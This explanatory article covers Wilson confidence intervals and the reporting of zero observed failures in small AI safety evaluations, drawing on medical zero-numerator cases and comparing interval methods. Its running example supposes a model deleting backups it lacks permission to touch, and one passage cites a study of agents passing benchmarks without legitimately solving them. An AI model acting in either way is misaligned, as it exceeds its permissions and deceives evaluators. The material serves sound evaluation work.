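# Wilson confidence intervals for small safety evaluations, and how to report zero observed failures

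## Why zero observed failures does not mean a zero failure rate

A safety evaluation puts an AI system through a series of test situations and counts how often it does something dangerous or forbidden. Many evaluations have only a few dozen or a few hundred runs, and the count is often zero. Statisticians use the number of runs and the number of failures to calculate a confidence interval, which is a range of values for the true failure rate. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Bidwell Wilson published in 1927, is one of several ways to calculate this range. It works well with small samples and with rates near zero, where the formula in most introductory textbooks does not.

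A system with a substantial failure rate can easily pass a short test without a single failure, which is why we need a range of plausible failure rates.

### Twenty runs and no failure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI model deletes backups it has no permission to touch. She gives the model control of a file server and asks it to free up space. She runs the test 20 times, starting afresh each time, and the model never deletes a backup.

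Each run is a trial, meaning one independent opportunity for a failure, and a failure is an occurrence of the unsafe behaviour that the evaluation looks for. The number of trials is n, here 20, and the number of observed failures is k, here 0. An evaluation with k = 0 is called a clean result. The true failure rate, p, is the share of trials that would be failures if the evaluator could repeat the run endlessly under the same conditions. The evaluator can't observe p and can only estimate it from the observed rate k/n, which varies from one batch of 20 trials to the next even when the model doesn't change.

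The binomial model connects these quantities. It assumes that every trial has the same failure rate p and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on another, an assumption that evaluators can easily break by counting near-copies of one prompt as separate trials. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k of the n trials fail. For k = 0 the first two factors equal 1 and only (1 − p)^n remains. The same expression follows from common sense: one trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n passes in a row have that probability multiplied by itself n times.

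If the model's true rate of deleting a backup is 5%, it still has a 36% chance of producing 20 clean runs (0.95^20 = 0.358). With a true rate of 10%, the chance is 12%, and with a rate of 20%, it is about 1%. A model that fails once in a thousand runs gives a clean result 98% of the time, so 20 clean runs cannot distinguish it from the model that fails 5% of the time.

### From a clean result to an upper bound

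The evaluator can put the same formula to work in the other direction. For each possible value of p she asks how often a model with that rate would give a clean result, and she discards the values for which a clean result would be a rare piece of luck. By convention "rare" means less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and so

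p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 20, the 20th root of 0.05 is 0.861, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.861 = 13.9%. This is the largest failure rate compatible with zero observed failures at 95% confidence. A higher rate would produce zero failures in 20 trials less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the bound exact because it comes directly from binomial probabilities, without approximation.

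Taking logarithms of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n. Rounding this gives the rule of three, which needs no calculator: after n trials with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

| Clean trials (n) | Exact one-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
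| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The shortcut always gives a bound a little above the exact value, so it errs on the side of caution. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for n above 30, though they note that even at n = 20 it gives 15% compared with an exact value of 14%. For very small n it can give impossible values, such as a bound of 150% after two trials with no failures.

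When no failures are observed, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trials. Ten times as many trials without a failure give a bound about one tenth the size, so showing that failures are rare takes many trials, and no finite number brings the bound to zero.

### The problem of zero numerators

Medicine faced this problem well before AI evaluation existed. A surgeon who has never lost a patient and a vaccine trial without a serious side effect both have zero observed failures, and such cases are known in the literature as "zero-numerator problems". J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand made the rule of three familiar to doctors with "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. According to Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings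 of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown and it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of the 1983 paper's examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast medium, a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan, which causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on the first 167 patients given a new medium records no such reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old medium. Even the old medium, at a rate of 0.15%, would have a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients. The new medium may be safer, equally safe or a good deal worse, and the report gives doctors hardly any reason to switch.

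Eypasch and colleagues, surgeons in Cologne, applied the rule of three to keyhole surgery, which was growing rapidly. Surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths and no complications. The group collected well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which recorded a major blood-vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death, and calculated an upper bound on the rate of such injuries for each series. The bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, which correspond to series of about 750 and 25 patients. Given these bounds, the group called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare keyhole appendix surgery the method of choice based on a single study.

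Drug regulators expect companies to use the rule of three when a suspected side effect never appeared in trials. Hammad and colleagues, who work in the pharmaceutical industry, give an example of how weak the resulting bound can be. In a development programme, 6,000 patients are followed for six months, or 3,000 person-years, and none has liver failure. The upper bound is 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure occurs in the general population at 1 per 100,000 person-years, the company has excluded only rates more than a hundred times the ordinary one. Similarly, 300 AI safety trials with no failures give an upper bound of about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

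All these calculations assume that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask of any "zero events" claim how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

### What the 95% refers to

The result of the backup test does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's failure rate is below 13.9%. Misreading it this way matters when a decision depends on the number.

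The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of repeated experiments in which the method is meant to produce an interval containing the true rate. Hammad and colleagues give the example of computing an interval from each of a hundred identical samples of patients. About 95 of those intervals would contain the true value. The actual share is called coverage, and it can differ from the stated 95%.

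In the backup test, suppose that the evaluator always runs 20 trials and reports the exact one-sided 95% bound. She reports 13.9% with no failures, 21.6% with one, and higher bounds with more. If the model's true rate is 15%, her bound is too low only when she observes no failures, which happens with probability 0.85^20, or 3.9%, so coverage is 96.1%. If the true rate is 5%, coverage is 100%, because even her lowest possible bound is 13.9%. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and the 95% confidence level means only that. Once she has observed no failures, this particular model's true rate is either below 13.9% or above it, and the procedure doesn't assign a probability to either case.

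A probability for this particular model also requires a prior, which is a distribution that expresses how likely the various rates seemed before the test. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data. Winkler and colleagues use priors from the beta family, which keep the calculation simple. A Beta(a, b) prior followed by n trials without a failure becomes a Beta(a, b + n) distribution. If the analyst starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1), then after 20 trials without a failure she can say that p lies below 13.3% with 95% probability. This is so close to 13.9% that the misreading looks harmless.

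When no failures are observed, the choice of prior can greatly change the estimated risk. For a new contrast medium with zero events in 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues centre the prior on the old product's risk of 0.15% and allow a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After including the patient data, they find a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Even priors that statisticians commonly offer as neutral give widely different answers when no failures are observed. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should put real knowledge into the prior and report the whole posterior distribution.

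This advice suits cases where doctors have long experience with a similar product. It is harder to follow for a new AI model with new abilities, because two reasonable reviewers may hold very different priors, and observing zero failures is too weak a result to make them agree. The confidence bound avoids this disagreement because it doesn't require a prior, but it doesn't answer the question that most readers want answered.

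An upper bound on an error rate can mislead when it is used as an estimate in a later calculation. Winkler and colleagues give an example from an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. After about 13,000 correct negatives, the newborn daughter of one co-author, Smith, was the first baby to test positive. Calculating the chance that she was ill required the test's false-positive rate, but no false positive had yet been observed. Putting the "cautious" upper bound of 3/13,000 into Bayes' rule gives about a 2% chance of illness, while their best estimate of 1 in 14,000 gives about 5%. Using the upper bound therefore made her illness seem less likely, which was falsely reassuring. Anyone using an upper bound as an estimate should first check whether a higher or lower value is the cautious choice for that calculation.

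### One-sided and two-sided

The bound of 13.9% is one-sided, meaning it places the whole 5% error allowance on the upper end of the range. A two-sided 95% interval splits the allowance, with 2.5% for the range lying too low and 2.5% for it lying too high. After zero failures in n trials, its upper end is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which is 16.8% for 20 trials, 3.6% for 100 trials, and 0.37% for 1,000 trials. The shortcut becomes 3.7/n.

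With k = 0, the lower end of either range is zero. The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but the allowance at the lower end goes unused, so "0 to 16.8%" is in effect a one-sided statement at 97.5% confidence. Safety evaluators are nearly always concerned that the true rate is higher than it looks, and the one-sided bound addresses that concern directly. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator states which one was used. Two papers in the medical literature, by Eypasch and colleagues and by Hammad and colleagues, describe 3/n as the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval" without mentioning that it is the one-sided limit. A reader who checks it against the two-sided interval from a statistics package will find an upper limit nearly a quarter higher.

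### How the textbook interval collapses

Most people who have taken one statistics course know a different formula. The Wald interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors:

k/n ± 1.96 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n].

When there are no observed failures (k = 0), the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0 regardless of the number of trials, because its width is proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and the observed rate p̂ is 0. Ten trials without a failure give [0, 0], and so do ten thousand. Taken literally, the interval would mean that even one trial without a failure proves the failure rate is zero.

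With one failure in 20 trials, the observed rate is 5% and the Wald interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. The lower end is impossible, but the upper end is reasonable. Without that one failure, the upper end drops to zero.

For the model with a true failure rate of 5%, a 20-trial evaluation produces no failures 36% of the time, and the resulting interval always misses the true rate. The interval also misses in the few cases where the failure count is unusually high, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only 64% of experiments.

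*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, observes that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when investigators see no adverse events, and that clinical reports often omit the interval. Omitting the interval, like reporting it as [0, 0], gives the reader a zero with no indication of its uncertainty.

The Wald interval has zero width when k = 0 because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, and an observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error separately at each candidate value of p, so its width stays above zero even then.

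## How to compute a Wilson interval, and how it behaves near zero

Wilson used a separate standard error for each candidate failure rate in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 1927).

If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate k/n varies around p from one batch of trials to the next, with a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. When n is large, this variation is approximately normal, so k/n is within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. We can therefore test any candidate value of p by checking whether k/n is within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error calculated from that candidate. This is called a score test, and the 95% Wilson interval is the set of all values of p that pass.

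The backup test had 20 trials and no failures. For a candidate rate of 10%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the allowed distance is 1.96 times that, or 13.1 points. The observed rate of zero is 10 points away, so 10% is inside the interval. For a candidate rate of 20%, the standard error is 8.9 points and the allowed distance is 17.5 points. Zero is 20 points away, so 20% is outside the interval. The upper end of the interval is therefore between 10% and 20%.

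### Solving for the two limits

Nobody has to try the candidates one at a time, because the condition for keeping p turns into a quadratic equation. Write z for the number of standard errors that goes with the chosen confidence level, which is 1.96 for 95%. The evaluator keeps every p for which

|k/n − p| ≤ z × √[p(1 − p)/n].

Neither side can be negative, so she can square both:

(k/n − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n.

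Multiplying by n, expanding the square and collecting the powers of p gives

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is a parabola in p that opens upwards, so it is negative or zero only between its two roots. The surviving rates therefore form one unbroken range, and the roots are its ends. The quadratic formula, after some cancelling under the square root, gives

p = [k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

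This is the Wilson interval. For 95% confidence, z² is 3.84, z²/2 is 1.92 and z²/4 is 0.96.

With one failure in 20 trials, the first part of the numerator is 1 + 1.92 = 2.92. The sum under the square root is 0.95 + 0.96 = 1.91. Its square root is 1.382, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 2.71. The denominator is 23.84. The lower limit is (2.92 − 2.71)/23.84, or 0.9%, and the upper limit is (2.92 + 2.71)/23.84, or 23.6%. The Wald interval for the same data ran from −4.6% to 14.6%.

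The Wilson interval is lopsided here, extending about 4 points below the observed rate of 5% and nearly 19 points above it. As *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains, the method calculates the standard error at each limit from the candidate rate there, and for rates below one half, the candidate at the upper limit has the larger standard error.

With 50 failures in 100 trials, the Wilson interval is symmetric and runs from 40.4% to 59.6%. The Wald interval for the same data is slightly wider, from 40.2% to 59.8%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, show that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever the observed rate is between 15% and 85%, for any number of trials. The Wilson method's better results therefore don't come simply from wider intervals everywhere.

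### Why the centre is not the observed rate

The centre of the Wilson interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²). At 95% confidence, this is the failure rate the evaluator would have seen if she had added 1.92 failures and 1.92 passes to her data. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) calls it a shrinkage estimator. It is also a weighted average of the observed rate and one half:

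centre = (k/n) × n/(n + z²) + (1/2) × z²/(n + z²).

The center of a 95% Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half. With 20 trials, the observed rate has a weight of 84% and one half has a weight of 16%, so one failure in 20 gives a center of 12.3%, well above the observed 5%. With 1,000 trials, the weight on one half is under 0.4% and has little effect on the center.

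Agresti and Coull point out that the squared standard error in the Wilson formula, which determines the interval's width, is also a weighted average. It combines the variance calculated at the observed rate with the variance calculated at one half. When the evaluator sees no failures, the first variance is zero, but the second is still positive and keeps the interval from shrinking to a single point.

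The pull towards one half has little justification when failures are rare. Agresti and Coull note that rounding the added 1.92 to 2 gives the same estimate as a Bayesian analysis with a Beta(2, 2) prior, which treats rates around 50% as the most likely. Hardly anyone believes that about the rate at which a model deletes backups. For safety work the pull is at least cautious, since it moves the interval up, but it makes the centre a poor estimate of the failure rate. After 20 clean trials the centre is 8.1%, which mostly reflects the formula rather than the data. The estimate reported beside the interval should be the observed rate.

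### The interval after a clean result

When k = 0 the formula becomes very short. Both parts of the numerator equal z²/2, so the lower limit is exactly zero and the upper limit is

z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84) at 95% confidence.

The score test gives the same answer directly. With no failures, its condition is p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and rearranging gives p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

For the backup test, the interval is 0 to 3.84/23.84, or 0 to 16.1%. For 100 clean trials, it is 0 to 3.7%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models behave under different deployments, has 30 trials for each model and condition. It reports an interval of 0 to 3.84/33.84, or 0 to 0.114, where a behaviour never appeared, and 0.886 to 1 where it appeared in every trial. The paper notes that these intervals describe sampling variation within one cell of the table and cannot support conclusions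 about other scenarios, because the study used only one scenario.

*Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) compares the k = 0 formula with the rule of three. The two look alike, but for one or two trials 3/n is above 100%, while the Wilson upper bound stays below it. After two clean trials the Wilson bound is 65.8%, which is too high to be useful in practice. With larger samples it is close to the two-sided shortcut of 3.7/n, which is the right one to compare it with.

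### How fast the interval narrows

When no trials fail, the width of the interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is roughly proportional to 1/n. When about half the trials fail, the width shrinks only as 1/√n. The term k(n − k)/n under the square root is then about n/4, so the root grows like √n while the denominator grows like n.

| Trials (n) | Width with no failures (percentage points) | Width with half the trials failing (percentage points) |
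|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8 | 52.7 |
| 20 | 16.1 | 40.1 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 19.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.038 | 2.0 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 trials narrows the Wilson interval by a factor of 96 when no trials fail and by a factor of about 10 when half of them fail. If none of 100 trials fails, the interval excludes most failure rates, but 100 trials are far too few to estimate a rate near 50% precisely.

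The fast shrinkage depends on the failure count staying at zero. If the true rate is 5%, failures start to appear as the evaluator adds trials, and the interval then narrows more slowly. One failure in 20 trials gives a width of 22.7 percentage points, five in 100 give 9.0, and 50 in 1,000 give 2.7. Increasing the number of trials tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, cuts the width only by a factor of a little more than three.

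### Coverage jumps as the true rate changes

The Wilson interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve, so a nominal 95% interval does not have exactly 95% coverage. For any true rate p and sample size n, the actual coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of the counts from 0 to n whose intervals contain p. When p or n changes slightly, one count's interval may stop containing p, and the coverage drops abruptly by that count's probability.

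Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, used this calculation to show that the Wald interval can behave badly even with hundreds of trials. For a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage climbs slowly as n grows, reaches 94.5% at n = 591, and then falls to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop comes from experiments with exactly one failure. The upper end of their interval is 0.5006% with 591 trials, which just includes the true rate, but 0.4997% with 592 trials, which excludes it. About 15% of experiments with 592 trials have exactly one failure, and their intervals now all miss the true rate. The coverage recovers to 94.8% at n = 953 and falls again to 85.2% at n = 954.

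At both n = 591 and n = 592, the Wilson interval contains 0.5% for every count from 0 to 6, so its coverage at a true rate of 0.5% is about 97%.

Textbooks usually warn that the Wald interval needs a minimum number of expected failures and expected passes, often 5 or 10 of each. Brown and colleagues checked these warnings in 11 popular texts and found them unreliable. With n = 40 and p = 50%, for example, there are 20 expected failures and 20 expected passes, but the coverage is only 91.9%. For very large n and at least five expected failures, the Wald interval's coverage can fall as low as 87.0%, while the Wilson interval's stays at 93.6% or above. With at least one expected failure, these minimums are 86.0% for Wald and 92% for Wilson.

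The Wilson interval's advantage is even clearer when coverage is averaged over all possible true rates. Agresti and Coull did this with equal weight on every rate from 0 to 100%. The Wald interval's mean coverage was 64.1% for five trials, 87.5% for 30 and 92.2% for 100. The Wilson interval's was between 95.1% and 95.5% at every sample size they tabulated, down to five trials. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* also finds higher mean coverage for the Wilson interval with 20 trials, at 95.3% compared with 85.1% for the Wald interval.

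An evenly weighted average doesn't quite suit safety evaluators, who mostly deal with rates in the lowest few per cent. The Wilson interval still does better than the Wald interval at those rates, but not as well as the averages suggest. For 20 trials and a true rate of 5%, its coverage is 92.5%, compared with 64% for the Wald interval. It misses the true rate whenever the model fails three or more times, because the lower limit after three failures in 20 is 5.2%.

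### The dip just above zero

Brown and colleagues also found that the Wilson interval does much worse when the true rate is 0.1765/n, where its coverage for large n is only 83.8%. A dip about this deep exists for every n, and it moves towards zero as n grows. Agresti and Coull give a minimum coverage of 83.5% for n = 10, at a true rate of 1.8%, and of 83.8% for n = 100, at a true rate of 0.2%.

The cause is the lower limit after one failure, which is 0.89% for 20 trials. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.85%. It has no failures 84.3% of the time, and the interval is then 0 to 16.1%, which contains 0.85%. After one failure, the interval starts at 0.89%, above the true rate, and after two or more it starts higher still. The coverage is therefore 84.3%. If the true rate is 0.90% instead, the interval after one failure also contains it, and the coverage rises to 98.6%.

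For large n the lower limit after one failure is approximately

(1 + z²/2 − z√(1 + z²/4))/n = 0.1765/n,

and the chance of a clean result at that rate is about e^(−0.1765), which is 0.838. Smaller dips of the same kind occur just below the lower limits after two and three failures, where the coverage for large n goes down to about 89.5% and 91.6%.

Agresti and Coull do not consider the dip a serious objection, since it affects so few of the possible rates. Coverage is below 90% for 1% of rates between 0 and 100% with 20 trials, and for 0.2% with 100 trials. That argument is weaker for safety work, because a reasonably well-behaved model may well fail at one of the affected rates. With 20 trials, half of these rates are near 100%, because coverage is symmetrical about 50%, but most of the other half are between about 0.5% and 0.9%, and the rest are just below 2.8%.

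The dip in coverage is not a concern after zero observed failures, because the interval then starts at zero and contains every rate in the region of the dip. At those rates, the interval misses the true rate only when the model fails at least once and the lower limit is too high, so it overstates the failure rate. That error matters to someone who uses the lower limit to claim that a system fails more often than some threshold.

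Brown and colleagues offer a correction for that case. When n is large and p is small, the number of failures nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, so the probability of a clean result is about e^(−λ). They set the lower limit after one failure at λ/n, choosing λ so that e^(−λ) = 0.95, which gives 0.051/n. When the true rate is just below this limit, only the interval for a clean result contains it, as before, but a clean result now has a probability of about 95%. After two failures the corrected limit is 0.355/n instead of roughly 0.548/n, and after three it is 0.818/n. They recommend correcting the first two limits for n below 50 and the first three for n from 51 to about 100 or a little more.

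For one failure in 20 trials, the correction reduces the lower limit from 0.9% to 0.26% and leaves the upper limit at 23.6%. It does not change the interval for zero failures. In their reply to the discussants of their paper, Brown and colleagues say they are ambivalent about such changes, because other corrections at the boundary were possible and the choice of this one is somewhat ad hoc.

### The upper end after a clean result

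With zero observed failures, the risk is that the upper bound is below the system's true failure rate, because a dangerous system may pass every trial by chance. A two-sided 95% interval is supposed to allow this error 2.5% of the time.

With no failures in ten trials, the upper bound of the 95% Wilson interval is 27.8%. A system with a true failure rate just above 27.8% passes all ten trials with probability 0.722^10, or 3.9%, so its true rate lies above the bound about one and a half times as often as the nominal 2.5%. For n trials, the corresponding probability is [n/(n + z²)]^n, which falls as n grows and approaches e^(−3.84), or about 2.1%.

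| Clean trials (n) | Wilson upper bound (two-sided 95%) | Chance of a clean result at a true rate just above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.2% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 11.4% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 2.2% |

At the upper bound, the chance of zero failures is above 2.5% for n up to 45 and below it from n = 46 onwards. This happens because the normal approximation makes two errors with opposite effects. It treats the number of failures as continuous, although failures come in whole numbers, and this makes the probability of zero failures look too small. It also ignores the skew of the binomial distribution, which has a short tail towards zero when p is small, and this makes the same probability look too large. With few trials the bound is a fairly high rate, so the skew is mild and the first error is larger. With many trials the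 bound is close to zero and the second error is slightly larger.

The shortfall is modest at the sample sizes most evaluators use. For the backup test, the Wilson bound is 16.1% and the binomial calculation gave 16.8%, a difference too small to change any sensible decision about a file server. An evaluator with ten trials or fewer should be more careful, because the Wilson bound is then noticeably too low and understates how high the failure rate could be.

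The Wilson interval's good two-sided coverage hides this. Brown and colleagues explain that its one-sided error rates are each inaccurate but largely offset each other. For large n and a true rate just above the clean-result bound, the interval lies too low about 2.1% of the time and too high about 4.2% of the time, against a nominal 2.5% for each. The total is a little over 6%, not far from the nominal 5%. Brown and colleagues take no strong position on whether a two-sided interval should also be accurate at each end, but they suggest that it may depend on whether people will read the bounds one at a time. Safety evaluators nearly always do after a clean result, which is a reason to check the upper bound separately or use a bound designed to be one-sided.

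### Coverage with only three runs

Agentic tests, in which a model operates software over many steps, are slow and expensive, and evaluators often run each task only a few times. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen, describes three runs as the typical budget. It recommends the Wilson interval for such tests and states that the interval provides near-nominal coverage "even for R as small as 3", where R is the number of runs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (September 2026), which studies AI agents that pass benchmark tasks without legitimately solving them, uses Wilson intervals partly because they keep approximately nominal coverage for small n.

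With three runs there are only four possible results, and anyone can check the claim by hand.

| Failures in 3 runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 56.2% |
| 1 | 6.1% to 79.2% |
| 2 | 20.8% to 93.9% |
| 3 | 43.8% to 100% |

With three runs, if the true failure rate is just below 6.1%, the Wilson interval contains it only when no failures are observed. The probability of that is 0.939^3, or about 83%, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true rate about one time in six. Coverage is 88.9% when the true rate is just below 20.8%, and it is under 90% for about 8% of all possible rates.

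D'Oro and colleagues support their claim with a simulation. They calibrated its true success rates to their own benchmark results, in which agents failed every run in about 68% of the task configurations and succeeded in every run in about 32%. With three runs, the Wald interval's coverage was 25%, mainly because the interval has zero width when all three outcomes are the same. The Wilson interval's coverage was close to 95%, even with a single run. These percentages are averages over many true rates, most of them near 0 or 100%. If the true rates are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the Wilson interval's average coverage with three runs is 95.6%, so the claim is sound as a statement about averages.

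The interval's nominal coverage holds on average across rates, but not for each rate separately. A benchmark team that computes thousands of intervals, one for each configuration, can reasonably rely on the average, since intervals with too much coverage offset those with too little. An evaluator who tests one model for one dangerous behaviour has a single unknown rate, and coverage at that rate may be too low. With three runs, the interval is also weakest when no failures are observed. A model that misbehaves slightly more than 56.2% of the time will pass all three runs 8.4% of the time, more than three times the nominal 2.5%, and its evaluator will then report an upper bound below its true rate.

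## Choosing between the Wilson interval and its alternatives

The Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation. Other methods work directly from binomial probabilities or combine them with a prior. The methods can give noticeably different upper bounds on the failure rate when no failures are observed, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the data.

### How the alternatives are built

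The Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, applies to any count the reasoning that gave 13.9% for the backup test. After k failures in n trials, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur exactly 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would occur exactly 2.5% of the time. Statistics packages obtain both from the beta distribution: the lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k). With k = 0 the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is

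1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For one failure in 20 trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.13% to 24.9%, compared with 0.9% to 23.6% for the Wilson interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%, because the true rate falls outside each limit at most 2.5% of the time.

Agresti and Coull wanted a formula that beginners could remember. Their interval adds two failures and two passes to the data and then applies the Wald formula to the enlarged sample. Writing p̃ for (k + 2)/(n + 4), the interval is

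p̃ ± 1.96 × √[p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + 4)].

The two failures that the Agresti-Coull interval adds are the Wilson formula's 1.92 rounded up, so the two intervals have nearly the same centre. The Agresti-Coull interval is wider because it uses the variance at that centre, whereas the Wilson interval uses a weighted average of two variances. For one failure in 20 trials, the Agresti-Coull interval runs from −0.7% to 25.7%. With no failures, its upper limit is 19.4% after 20 trials and 4.6% after 100, the latter about a quarter above the Wilson limit of 3.7%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti-Coull interval for samples of 40 or more because it is simple to present. When there are no failures, the Wilson formula is even simpler and gives a lower upper limit.

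A Bayesian interval with a Beta(a, b) prior comes from the distribution Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k failures in n trials, and the usual 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), a clean result leads to Beta(1, n + 1). The probability that p is above some value u is then (1 − u)^(n + 1), so the 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

When no failures are observed, the 95% upper bound from a uniform prior equals the exact one-sided bound for one additional trial, also with no failures. For 20 trials, the uniform prior therefore gives 13.3%, compared with an exact bound of 13.9%.

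The other common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), which leads to Beta(1/2, n + 1/2) after zero observed failures. Finding the interval limits requires software or a printed table. Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to zero when k = 0 and use the 97.5% point as the upper limit, which gives 11.7% for 20 trials. This is lower than the other bounds because the Jeffreys prior puts more probability near 0 and 100%. Before any data, it gives a 6.4% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior.

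### Upper bounds after a clean result

All the bounds in the table are at 95% confidence.

| Clean trials (n) | Wilson, two-sided | Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | Jeffreys, two-sided | Exact, one-sided | Wilson, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 25.9% | 21.3% |
| 20 | 16.1% | 16.8% | 11.7% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| 50 | 7.13% | 7.11% | 4.88% | 5.82% | 5.13% |
| 100 | 3.70% | 3.62% | 2.47% | 2.95% | 2.63% |
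| 300 | 1.26% | 1.22% | 0.83% | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| 1,000 | 0.383% | 0.368% | 0.251% | 0.299% | 0.270% |
| Large n | 3.84/n | 3.69/n | 2.51/n | 3.00/n | 2.71/n |

When no failures are observed, the two-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is below the Clopper-Pearson bound for up to 45 trials and above it for 46 or more. For n trials, the Wilson bound is the rate p at which p/(1 − p) equals 3.84/n, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is the rate at which −ln(1 − p) equals 3.69/n. With many trials, the bounds are small and both expressions are close to p, so the Wilson bound is higher because its constant is larger. With few trials, the bounds are large, and the Wilson bound is lower because p/(1 − p) grows faster than −ln(1 − p).

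With zero failures, the Wilson interval is slightly wider than the exact one from 46 trials onward, so an evaluator can't assume that it is always tighter. The difference is negligible near that sample size (at n = 45, the upper bounds are 7.865% for Wilson and 7.871% for exact). For one failure in 20 trials, the Wilson interval is tighter, with a width of 22.7 percentage points against 24.7.

### The one-sided Wilson bound is too low

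An evaluator who wants a one-sided 95% bound might replace 1.96 with 1.645 in the Wilson formula. With zero observed failures, the upper bound becomes 2.71/(n + 2.71), or about 2.71/n.

For ten trials with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 21.3%. A system whose true failure rate is just above 21.3% passes all ten trials with probability 0.787^10, or 9%, although a 95% bound should allow this only 5% of the time. The probability falls to 7.9% for 20 trials and 6.9% for 100, but it approaches e^(−2.71), or 6.7%, so it never reaches 5%. When n is large, each zero-failure bound is roughly a constant divided by n. For two-sided intervals the constant is 3.84 for Wilson and 3.69 for the exact method, and the Wilson bound is higher from n = 46. For one-sided bounds the constants are 2.71 and 3.00, and the Wilson bound is lower for every n.

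Looney and McCracken (2012), in *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, describe a dentist who wanted to know whether three electrical dental devices interfere with neurostimulators. There were no failures in 70 trials. They calculated eight one-sided 95% upper bounds, which ranged from 3.2% to 5.8%. The Wilson bound was 3.7% and the exact bound was 4.2%. A neurostimulator with a failure rate just above 3.7% would have had a 7% chance of passing all 70 trials. Looney and McCracken prefer the exact bound when there are no failures, partly because it is easy to compute and moderate in length. The 5.8% bound comes from the Agresti-Coull method with its usual two added failures, which suit a two-sided interval. Adding 1.35 failures and 1.35 passes, to match the one-sided critical value of 1.645, would have given 4.5%.

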